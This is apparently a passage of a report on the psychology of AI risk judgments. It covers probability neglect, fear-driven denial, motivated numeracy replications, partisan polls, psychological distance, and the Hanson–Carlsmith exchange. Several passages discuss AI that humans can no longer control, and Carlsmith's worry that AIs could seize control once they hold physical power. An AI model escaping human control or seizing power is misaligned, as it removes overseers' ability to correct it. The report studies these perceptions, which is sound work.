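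| Outcome to avoid | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the outcome went from very unlikely to almost certain, the amount people offered to avoid it rose 18-fold for the cash loss but less than doubled for the shock. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered 70 times that.

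In Rottenstreich and Hsee's study, the shocks were imaginary, and each person saw only one probability, with no other to compare it with. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred a kiss from a film star to cash when the chance of getting either was small, but preferred the cash when both were certain. That result failed to replicate when Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the test in many laboratories and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. This doesn't refute the result for shocks, but it weakens the general claim that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. *A shocking experiment* used real shocks, and its participants gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, but they were far from ignoring probability.

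The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a theory of regulation on such findings. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that when a danger arouses intense emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and respond far too little to its likelihood. He was writing in the year after the September 11 attacks, when many Americans had stopped flying. People in that state demand laws against very unlikely dangers, and politicians can exploit this for selfish or public-spirited reasons. Sunstein adds that probability neglect can also lead people to treat a risk as nonexistent when it is far from trivial over a lifetime.

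Probability neglect is mainly about what people do, and less about what they believe. Rottenstreich and Hsee told their subjects the probability, so nobody had to estimate it. Some of the people in Sunstein's examples refuse to fly even though they admit that the risk is exceedingly small. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) likewise argue that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it. Probability neglect could therefore explain why someone campaigns as hard against a 0.1 percent chance of extinction as against a 10 percent chance, but not why they believe the chance is 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

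It also isn't always a mistake to support the same policy at very different probabilities. The imaginary $80 billion program from the start of this report cut a 0.1 percent risk by a tenth, at $100,000 per expected life saved. If the risk were 10 percent and the program again cut it by a tenth, each life would cost $1,000. A person who thinks $100,000 is a reasonable price should support the program in both cases. They would be neglecting probability if they saw no reason to spend more when the risk was a hundred times larger. A skeptic who opposed any spending as firmly at 10 percent as at 0.1 percent would be making the same mistake.

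### When fear makes people look away

Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objection describes a different reaction, in which people escape a fear by denying its cause. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation, the extended parallel process model. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they ignore the warning. If it frightens them, they consider whether any remedy works and whether they could carry it out themselves. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. People who see no workable remedy try to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the person warning them is manipulating them.

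How people respond to fear depends on whether they believe they can do something effective about the danger. A more frightening warning should make people who see a remedy more likely to act, and people who see none more likely to avoid thinking about the danger.

Experiments support the part of the model about remedies better than the part about denial. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies of frightening messages, with more than 27,000 participants in total. The messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction, and worked better when they described an effective action. The researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired. But most such research concerns health, where some remedy usually exists even if the message doesn't mention it.

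Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder with no cure, comes closer to a danger nobody can avert. A genetic test can tell people at risk whether they will develop it. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few of them take the test before they have symptoms. Those who had not taken it were optimistic about their chances and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not carry the gene. Avoiding the test may be a sensible choice for someone who would rather not know. The optimism is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning, because avoiding the test gave them no evidence that they were healthy.

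If fear without a remedy makes people deny the risk from AI, their estimates should depend on what they think anyone can do about it. Experimenters could test this by giving everyone the same evidence of danger and telling half of them about a promising way to control AI systems. On the evidence alone, that half should give a lower probability of catastrophe, since the remedy might work. If they gave a higher one, that would be a strong sign that the others had been protecting themselves from fear. Experimenters would do better to ask how great the danger would be if nobody used the remedy, because honest reasoners in both groups should then give the same answer.

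### Where people place AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues applied a short version of the older method to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value* (2024), later published in a journal as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). They surveyed about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany and the Netherlands. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. Most statements concerned ordinary uses or social effects, but a few described a catastrophe. They converted the answers to a scale from −100 (very unlikely, or very low risk) to +100.

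| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 25 | 30 | 10 | 43 |
| decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations | 55 | 25 | 56 | 58 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 79 | 47 | 5 | 21 |
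| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

These scores are not probabilities, so the public's −20 does not translate into an estimated chance of extinction. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated any one statement.

The public gave the destruction of humanity a risk score of 42, not far above the average of 35 for all 71 statements and well below the score for AI that makes hiring decisions. If dread drove these ratings, it should have come near the top. People may have given it a lower risk score because they thought it unlikely, although likelihood and risk ratings were not significantly correlated across the 71 statements (0.15 for the public and 0.04 for the experts). Perhaps extinction seemed too much like a film plot to frighten respondents. Brauner and colleagues say that ratings of such brief scenarios capture quick emotional reactions more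 than careful thought.

Loss of control fits the theory of dread better. The public in the German survey rated it more likely and riskier than extinction. Americans seem to share this fear. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said the public worries that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable, while experts are far more optimistic. Uncontrollability is one of the qualities that made people dread nuclear power so much. But the German survey used a single rating of risk and had no scales for dread, control or the number of people killed at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

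There is more support for the affect heuristic, and it seems to apply to experts as well. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.53 for the experts and −0.52 for the public. Some of this must be realistic, since crime, for example, is both risky and useless to most people. The statement that AI will be ahead of humans in its abilities is more revealing, because such an AI could do great good or great harm. The public rated its risk at 43 and its benefit at 10, while the experts rated its risk at 10 and its benefit at 46, so each group saw mostly one side. The experts also tended to think the more beneficial scenarios were more likely (a correlation of 0.35). That might reflect hope, or it might be because people build things they expect to be useful.

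The survey offers little support for the idea that skeptics judge the risk to be low in order to avoid fear. Witte's model predicts the most denial among people who feel unable to act. AI researchers can do more about the danger than typical members of the public can, yet they rated extinction far less likely than the public did. Individual researchers may still feel powerless, for instance because they believe a competitor would build the same system anyway. Brauner and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt powerless or why they gave their ratings.

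An experiment on warnings also provides evidence against flight, at least among the general public. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some of their 10,800 participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. Those participants became more concerned about such risks, and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. If many had responded by denying the danger, concern about it should have risen little or even fallen. But a few headlines in a survey are unlikely to cause the kind of fear that a person at risk of Huntington's disease lives with. The experiment is also weak evidence about researchers who have heard the warnings for years.

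The headline experiment doesn't show that dread inflated anyone's estimate either. A person who had never heard that experts worry about extinction could become more concerned just from learning that they do. To separate the effect of dread from the effect of new information, experimenters would need to keep the information constant and vary only how frightening it is, much as Johnson and Tversky did with their newspaper stories.

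### What a death count leaves out

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, consider the lay idea of risk richer than the experts' because it includes the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. They disagree with critics of the public's reaction to nuclear power, who usually take annual deaths as the correct measure of risk.

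Later accidents gave each side some evidence. About 30 people died within months of the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, and the usual official projection of eventual deaths among the most exposed people is about 4,000. That is far fewer than many of the lay respondents had expected in a disastrous year. But the authorities also had to move some 350,000 people from their homes, a harm that a death count leaves out.

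For extinction, the omission matters more. Suppose one hazard kills 8,000 people every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion. Both cause the same number of deaths in expectation:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000.

When a hazard kills some people each year, the survivors can mourn, learn from what happened and try to prevent it. A hazard that kills everyone leaves nobody to do this and no future generations, so a person who dreads it more has noticed a real difference. An expert who relied on recorded deaths would score that hazard at zero every year until it happened.

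This defense of dread works better for some sources of dread than for others. Irreversibility makes an outcome worse but no more likely, whereas lack of control can also make it more likely. If people could not switch off or correct a dangerous AI system, a mistake they would otherwise have fixed could become a catastrophe, so evidence that control is weak should raise the estimate. Someone whose dread responds to such evidence should become less afraid if engineers demonstrated a reliable way to stop these systems. If the fear and the estimate did not change, the person would need some other reason for them.

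Sunstein is more critical of lay judgment. He grants that ordinary people sometimes have rational concerns that experts disregard, but he thinks people who consider how bad an outcome is and not how likely it is are thinking less clearly than the experts. He makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, he says, people might do well to follow a rule known as maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Some people would put AI catastrophe in that category because there is so little past experience to go on. Maximin would then favor great caution, unless caution had a comparably terrible worst case. A skeptic could answer that it does, since a world that held back AI might lack the means to stop an engineered pandemic. If extinction is the worst case on both sides, maximin favors neither, and people have to ask on which side it is more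 likely.

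## Group identity: what climate research found, and whether AI is the same

People can also judge a risk high or low for social reasons. In identity-protective cognition, people accept or reject evidence to stay in good standing with their group. Most of the research on it concerns climate change, gun control and other questions that divide American political parties. Whether it applies to AI catastrophe depends partly on whether opinions about AI have become a mark of group membership.

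### Why conforming pays

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) begin the argument for identity-protective cognition by pointing out that an ordinary person's votes and purchases will not noticeably change the danger from climate change. But their opinion about it can change how friends and coworkers treat them. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about the climate might be shunned, and so might an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax.

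Some invented figures show how lopsided the incentives are. Suppose good climate policy would be worth $100,000 to someone over their lifetime, and their own opinion has a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing it about. Being right is then worth

$100,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.01

to them, and almost any friendship is worth more than a cent. If everyone responds to these incentives, the public may fail to agree about a danger that threatens all of them.

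This explains why the refinery worker might keep quiet, but he could still worry in private. Kahan and colleagues reply that people also want to avoid inner conflict, and that they seek out and believe agreeable evidence without noticing. That part of the argument needs evidence about how people reason, not just about their incentives.

### Knowledge and polarization

The 2012 study used a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. They rated, from 0 to 10, the risk that climate change poses to health, safety or prosperity. They also answered basic questions about physics and biology and solved 14 mathematical word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information. Other questions measured their values. "Hierarchical individualists" accept social ranks and want society to leave individuals alone. "Egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality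 and more collective responsibility.

People with higher science literacy and numeracy were very slightly less worried about climate change (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09). They should have been more worried if people underrated the risk because they did not understand the science. Values mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15. As combined scores for science literacy and numeracy rose, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the people who scored highest. The same was true for nuclear power.

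These correlations are tiny. The combined score, with a correlation of −0.12, accounts for about 1.4 percent of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists. The result still counts against the idea that more science education would close the gap. But a survey can't show that people used their knowledge to defend their group, since people who know more science may also have read more of what their own side writes. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

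They later ran one themselves. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional study and asked what the results meant. Some people saw a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Of the 298 who used it, 223 improved (75 percent), compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (84 percent). The cream still seems to work at first glance, because 223 is much larger than any other number in the table. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers favored the cream. Two more versions kept the numbers but replaced the patients with cities, the cream with a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the rash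 with crime.

Overall, 59 percent of the participants got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, numerate people did better and politics made no difference. On the gun ban question, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy, who got about three of nine numeracy test questions right, and 45 points among people who got about seven right.

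Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate people work out the percentages only when they dislike what they see at first glance. A numerate liberal who glances at the table and thinks the ban raised crime will check the figures, while one who thinks it cut crime will stop there. Kruglanski called this early stopping "freezing". But the estimated 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4.

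### What survived the replications

Motivated numeracy is the idea that skill with numbers makes partisans more biased, and it has not held up well. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) set their analysis plan in advance and repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people. Participants again favored answers that suited their politics, but the researchers found no good evidence that more numerate people generally did so more.

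Kahan and Ellen Peters had argued that earlier failures to replicate came from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that this would meet the criticism. Participants read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read it correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the advantage of a welcome answer was 19 points in the less numerate half and only 2 points in the more numerate half, the reverse of what motivated numeracy predicts.

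Stagnaro and colleagues count one other team that reproduced the original finding, six that failed to and three with mixed results. The count depends on how the finding is defined. For example, they list as a failure *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. Connor and colleagues report that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but did not find more polarization among the highly numerate. Some tests found no partisan bias, including *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), which used tables about the pandemic.

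A moderate bias toward welcome answers held up in the best replication, both among people who are good with numbers and among people who are not. Whether group identity causes this bias is less certain, because political identity and prior belief usually go together. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about the topic, the effect of identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. That is decent evidence that prior beliefs aren't the whole explanation, although a short question cannot capture everything a person already believes. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) points toward prior belief instead. Among 1,000 online participants, it found motivated numeracy when people were sorted by their prior attitude to the issue, but not when they were sorted by political identity.

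Yu and Opfer also showed people the same data as number lines, with the share of good and bad outcomes marked along each line. Accuracy was 75 percent higher than with tables, whether or not the result suited the reader's politics. Many wrong answers in these experiments must therefore come from trouble with fractions.

The 2012 survey found that the best-informed people were furthest apart on climate change. These replications don't refute that finding, but they weaken one explanation for it, that skilled reasoners use their skill to protect their group. Technically able people in the AI dispute can still be swayed by group loyalty, but these experiments give little reason to expect them to be more biased than others.

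They also leave open whether one political side is more stubborn than the other. Researchers who disagreed about this designed the tests together for *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025). Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them and rated them again. One statement was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors.

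In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, they moved 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme politics also moved a little less than moderates. The researchers still disagree about whether such small differences matter in theory, but they agree that their practical importance is doubtful. Moving less is also not necessarily a mistake, since the experiment did not establish how strong the evidence was. How someone votes is therefore a very weak guide to how they would respond to evidence about AI.

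### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, participants read that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, along with a proposed response. When the response was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22 percent of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology, 55 percent did. The proposed response made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

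Liberals behaved similarly when they disliked the remedy. In an experiment on violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common break-ins were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Whether a tax is a good idea has no bearing on how much the planet will warm, so this is closer to a pure case of motivated reasoning than most experiments on climate change. It is not entirely pure, because a Republican might infer from a proposed carbon tax that a political opponent wrote the text, and trust the temperature forecast less for that reason. The samples were also small, between 120 and 188 people in each experiment. The climate experiment can have included only a few dozen Republicans in each condition, so the 33-point gap is a rough estimate.

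### Whether parties divide over AI

US polls show hardly any division between the parties over whether AI is worrying. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The parties are much further apart on climate change, which 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called a major threat to the country in a 2022 Pew survey.

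The AI questions are about the pace of development and everyday use, and people could answer either with jobs or schoolwork in mind. They don't measure how likely people think extinction is. Still, if belief in AI catastrophe had become a way to signal loyalty to one party, that party's members would probably also be more worried about AI in general than the other party's, and the polls show no sign of that.

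The parties differ more over whom to trust. In Pew's 2025 data, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. The president was a Republican, so the gap may reflect opinions of him more than opinions about AI.

Differences between experts and the public are easier to find. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, experts thought AI was far less likely to destroy humanity than the public did. Severin Field surveyed experts and sorted them into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. But a difference between groups doesn't show that group loyalty caused it. Experts and the public know different things, and people may join a professional circle because they already share its views.

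The incentives that Kahan and colleagues describe apply only partly to AI. An ordinary person's opinion about AI catastrophe has as little effect on the outcome as their opinion about the climate, so being wrong does them almost no harm. But they benefit from conforming only if their friends care about the answer, and in most families and workplaces people probably don't yet. People who work on AI could face much stronger social penalties for disagreeing. A researcher in a group devoted to preventing catastrophe may lose friends by concluding that the danger is slight, and so may an engineer at a startup who concludes that the product should not exist. A few of these people could also affect what happens, which gives them a stronger reason than most people to be right, but nobody has measured whether that reason outweighs the pressure to conform.

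### How attitudes to AI affect the reading of evidence

One experiment tested directly for motivated reasoning about AI, though it concerned how well AI performs, not how dangerous it might become. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) adapted the skin-cream experiment for two samples of German adults, of 1,692 and 2,464 people. Participants compared AI with people at processing parking permits, self-driving cars with conventional ones, and AI with psychiatric experts at predicting whether released prisoners would commit another serious crime.

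The permit table, for example, gave the number of satisfied and dissatisfied applicants:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The clerks have more satisfied applicants, but the AI has the higher satisfaction rate, 83 percent against 78 percent. Some participants saw the figures reversed, so the clerks did better. A control group saw the same numbers with neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Before reading any table, everyone answered questions about their attitude to AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly.

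On parking permits, people whose attitude to AI strongly favored the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the control group, and people whose attitude strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for self-driving cars were similar. On predicting crime, people did worse when the correct answer was unwelcome, but no better when it was welcome. Attitudes to AI had no such effect when the tables had neutral labels, so the results were not simply due to a difference between enthusiasts and critics in their ability to read tables.

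People who liked AI tended to miss that it had done worse, and people who disliked it tended to make the opposite mistake. The figures compare people at the extremes of the attitude scale with the control group, so a typical participant's bias would be smaller. Political ideology did not substantially change the results, which fits the polls.

Hemesath and Tepe call this motivated reasoning, but prior belief could explain much of it, as in most of the political experiments. Their measure of negative attitudes includes both feelings, such as finding AI sinister, and beliefs, such as thinking that AI makes errors.

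The experiment also doesn't show how people judge the chance of extinction, for which no table of successes and failures exists. If attitudes can mislead people about a table with one correct answer, they could plausibly have more influence where the evidence is open to interpretation, but that is an inference from a different kind of task.

### "Doomers", "accelerationists" and the backlash of 2026

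Some groups in the AI dispute have acquired names. "Doomer" is mostly a term that skeptics use for people concerned about AI catastrophe. "Accelerationist" describes someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and some people call themselves that. From 2022, supporters of "effective accelerationism" added "e/acc" to their Twitter names. A label people choose for themselves is better evidence of a group identity than an insult from their opponents. Putting a belief in their name also makes it more embarrassing for them to give up.

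The answer to a factual question becomes a mark of identity when people tie it to their other loyalties. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" with "sustainability" and "social responsibility" as names for a campaign to demoralize society. A reader who accepts that grouping could reject warnings about AI along with environmentalism, without considering how AI systems work.

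The package became more openly political after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has supported much work on AI safety, is a "doomer cult". Another was that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after the resignation. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" are "a HOAX".

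Johnston, who is critical of the backlash, argues that people tied to the AI industry and the White House drove much of it. He picked accounts because they were promoting these attacks, so his data can show when such posts became more common but not how many people agree with them. A sudden rise would also be expected if sincere critics were responding to a thread with 173 million views. He acknowledges that some prominent accounts had no known ties to the industry, and that a few on the left dismissed the warnings as industry hype. Those left-wing accounts don't fit a simple contest between left and right.

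In the AP-NORC poll published on October 8, a month after the resignation, majorities of both parties still thought AI was developing too fast. The backlash had not made Republican voters enthusiastic about AI, but a month is a short time. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, roughly three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Between those polls, politicians and commentators had taken opposing sides. A small party gap on AI in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what the gap will be in 2036.

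There is some reason to expect that AI will not follow the same path. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become symbols of identity, and that Americans are not polarized over, for example, antibiotics or radiation from cell phones. But those questions do not raise the prospect of restricting a powerful industry, and no president has called concern about antibiotics a hoax. AI catastrophe is more like climate change in both respects.

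Researchers could look for polarization by asking the same people about AI every few months. If Trump's view is becoming a mark of loyalty, Republicans who follow politics closely should become less worried before other Republicans do, because they learn first what their side thinks. Democrats might also become more worried because Trump is not. If both shifts happened without new evidence about AI to explain them, that would be a strong sign that group identity was influencing people's views.

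### Solution aversion and AI

Proposed remedies for AI risk include licenses, mandatory tests, limits on computing power and a halt to development. Someone who dislikes government regulation has a motive to think the risk is small, as the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment did with climate change. The attacks that Johnston collected could reflect this motive, since they mix doubts about the danger with arguments against regulating it. But that mix could also arise without motivated reasoning, because a person who thinks the danger is imaginary has good reason to oppose rules against it.

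The only relevant experiment here, by Hemesath and Tepe, gives little support to the suspicion that people's views on AI regulation distort how they read evidence about AI. Those views hardly affected how people read a table about parking permits, and the effect for self-driving cars was doubtful. On predicting crime, people whose views conflicted with the correct answer were up to 15 percentage points less likely to choose it than the control group. The measure of people's views was weak, because the regulation questions did not fit together as a scale and the main analysis relied on a single one. The tables also concerned how well AI works, and someone can oppose regulation without being motivated to believe that AI outperforms a human clerk.

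The same kind of motive can also push the judged risk up. In the 2012 paper, Kahan and colleagues describe egalitarian communitarians as people who distrust industry and so like to believe that it is dangerous and should be restricted. A person who already wants to break up the big technology companies, or who resents what AI has done to illustrators, might likewise welcome the claim that AI could kill everyone, because it would justify a remedy they already favor for other reasons. The German participants who disliked AI and missed its better results showed something similar on a much smaller question. No study cited here has tested whether such feelings raise estimates of extinction risk.

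Dislike of AI companies can also lower a person's estimate of the risk. Critics who see the warnings as a sales pitch, or as a bid for rules that favor established firms, have a motive to dismiss the danger. So a person's opinion of the companies is not enough to predict the direction of their bias. We would also need to know what remedy they think would follow if the warnings were accepted, and whom they expect it to benefit.

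An experiment could test for solution aversion in both directions. Everyone would read the same evidence about the danger. Half would read that the leading proposal is a government license for every large AI system, and half that it is a prize fund for private companies that invent better safety methods. Everyone would then estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if nobody adopted any proposal. Opponents of regulation would show solution aversion if they gave lower estimates after reading about licenses than after reading about prizes. People who distrust companies would be making the same mistake in the other direction if they gave higher estimates after reading about licenses. Both versions should name the same neutral source for the evidence and the proposal, to address the problem in Campbell and Kay's design.

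## Psychological distance: risks that feel far away

People may give little thought to a danger that seems remote, even if they have no group to please and no strong views on regulation. Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself in the here and now. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) describes four dimensions: time, space, social relation (whether the event happens to people like oneself) and likelihood. A flood that might strike strangers on another continent in 2090 is distant on all four.

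Construal level theory holds that people picture distant events abstractly and near events concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love a year ahead, but about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel the day before. If the theory is right, people who think an AI catastrophe is far off should picture it as a vague idea, such as "the machines take over", rather than as a series of events in particular places.

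Calderon and colleagues then tested the theory in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people. Participants read a list of actions and chose between two descriptions of each, one about how a person does it and one about why. Locking a door can mean putting a key in the lock or securing the house. People who imagined the actions taking place next year chose the more abstract "why" description for 9.41 of 19 actions on average, and people who imagined them taking place tomorrow chose it for 9.09. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment. Distance in space and likelihood made no detectable difference. People chose the abstract description less often for socially distant people, but only because it sounded more flattering and they flattered those close to them.

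The study used a single questionnaire, which covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction. Next year is also much nearer than the dates in many AI forecasts. But in earlier tests, scores on the questionnaire changed substantially when researchers simply asked people to think abstractly. The theory is therefore a weak basis for claims about how people picture AI catastrophe.

### Why distance is not a motive

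People who neglect a remote danger are not necessarily engaged in motivated reasoning, because feeling that a danger is distant is different from wanting it to be. They may just be busy, or they may be right that the danger is remote. Likelihood is also one of the four dimensions of psychological distance, so explaining a low estimate by distance is circular if the catastrophe feels distant only because the person thinks it unlikely. Human extinction would affect everyone everywhere, so time is the main remaining dimension that could explain a low estimate.

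Motives can influence forecasts more easily when the predicted event is far in the future, whether or not that distance makes people think abstractly, because the feedback that could correct the forecast comes later. Forecasters can also easily adjust the date. An engineer who enjoys building AI systems could predict danger only after retirement, and a campaigner who wants people to act could predict it before the next election. Either might have good reasons for the date, so readers can't infer a motive from the date alone.

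### Do people think climate change is far away?

Climate campaigners have long assumed that people do little about climate change because it seems to threaten polar bears and future generations. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) examined this through interviews with 1,822 people in Britain in early 2010, who saw climate change as near in some ways and distant in others. Only 32 percent agreed that it would mostly affect areas far away, while 49 percent disagreed. About 53 percent thought it was likely to affect their local area, and 41 percent said Britain was already feeling the effects. But 46 percent thought it would mostly affect developing countries, and 70 percent agreed that its effects were uncertain.

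People who saw climate change as nearer were generally more concerned about it. The measures of distance together accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in concern, but this is partly because one of them overlapped with concern itself. The measure of uncertainty included whether people thought the seriousness of climate change was exaggerated, and someone who thinks so is obviously less concerned. Contrary to the campaigners' assumption, people who expected developing countries to suffer most were somewhat more prepared to cut their own energy use, perhaps because they felt an obligation to those countries.

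Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the later research and found little evidence that psychological distance is a major barrier to action. In opinion polls, most people saw climate change as happening now and close by. The percentages depended on how the question was worded, as Reynolds (2024) shows in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* In one poll, 76 percent of Americans said climate change was affecting their everyday life, while in another only 21 percent of Britons said it had already affected them significantly. Some studies found that people who saw climate change as distant did less about it, others found no relationship, and a few found that they did more.

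Experiments can test whether making a danger feel closer changes people's behavior, which correlations like these can't show. According to the psychologist Ben Newell, in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the review covered 30 studies and found very little evidence that reducing psychological distance increases action. For example, people who watched videos about local damage did not intend to do more than people who watched videos about damage elsewhere. Newell suggests trying instead to convince people that they can act and that their actions would work. In Witte's model of frightening messages, those two beliefs determine whether people confront a danger or avoid thinking about it.

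This evidence applies only partly to AI. People can feel a heat wave, but they have no local, present-day example of an AI catastrophe, so the danger may well seem more distant than climate change does. AI itself is close at hand, though, since it is on their phones. The climate studies do give reason to doubt that people who do little about a danger must think it is far away. But they measured concern and behavior, and none of the results above show whether people who felt closer to climate change judged it more accurately.

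### Fear of AI as fear of the future

The economist Robin Hanson has used the same theory to explain why people fear AI, rather than why they ignore it. He calls concrete thinking "near" mode and abstract thinking "far" mode. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias in April 2023, he argues that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. Usually they can tell themselves it is science fiction. ChatGPT made that harder, because people could suddenly see a world in which machines fill many human roles. He thinks they reacted as people did to nuclear energy, when they thought they could see that future clearly and wanted to stop it.

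Hanson supports this with an argument that the future was always going to be alien to us:

1. Human culture is very malleable.
2. Cultures have changed at roughly the rate at which technology and the economy have changed.
3. That rate will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

Hanson argues that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI, and that some of us may live to be in conflict with them. If people accept that prospect calmly but panic about AIs with different values, he concludes, they are mostly afraid of change. He acknowledges that the most dramatic scenario, in which one AI rapidly improves itself and kills everyone, differs from this generational change in speed and in how likely the victors would be to respect the property of obsolete humans, but he finds such speed implausible.

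The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that some differences deserve fear. It isn't prejudice, for example, to keep a neighbor who likes to murder people away from power. The important question is whether AIs would be more likely than future humans to kill everyone or seize control. Hanson thinks they wouldn't be, because companies will design AIs to fit into human jobs, and laws and social pressure will restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for either point. A system trained to do a job well may not share the values of the people who used to do it, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AIs have most of the physical power. But he grants that Hanson has noticed an uncomfortable problem. If future humans would come to have values we'd find horrifying, that would seem to call for more control over the future, and Carlsmith is uneasy about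 anyone having that control.

Carlsmith's reply is strong because it brings the dispute back to facts about AI. Hanson's diagnosis would show bias only if AIs were no more dangerous than our descendants, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is true. If Hanson is right about AIs, people who worry about them are mistaken whether or not they fear change.

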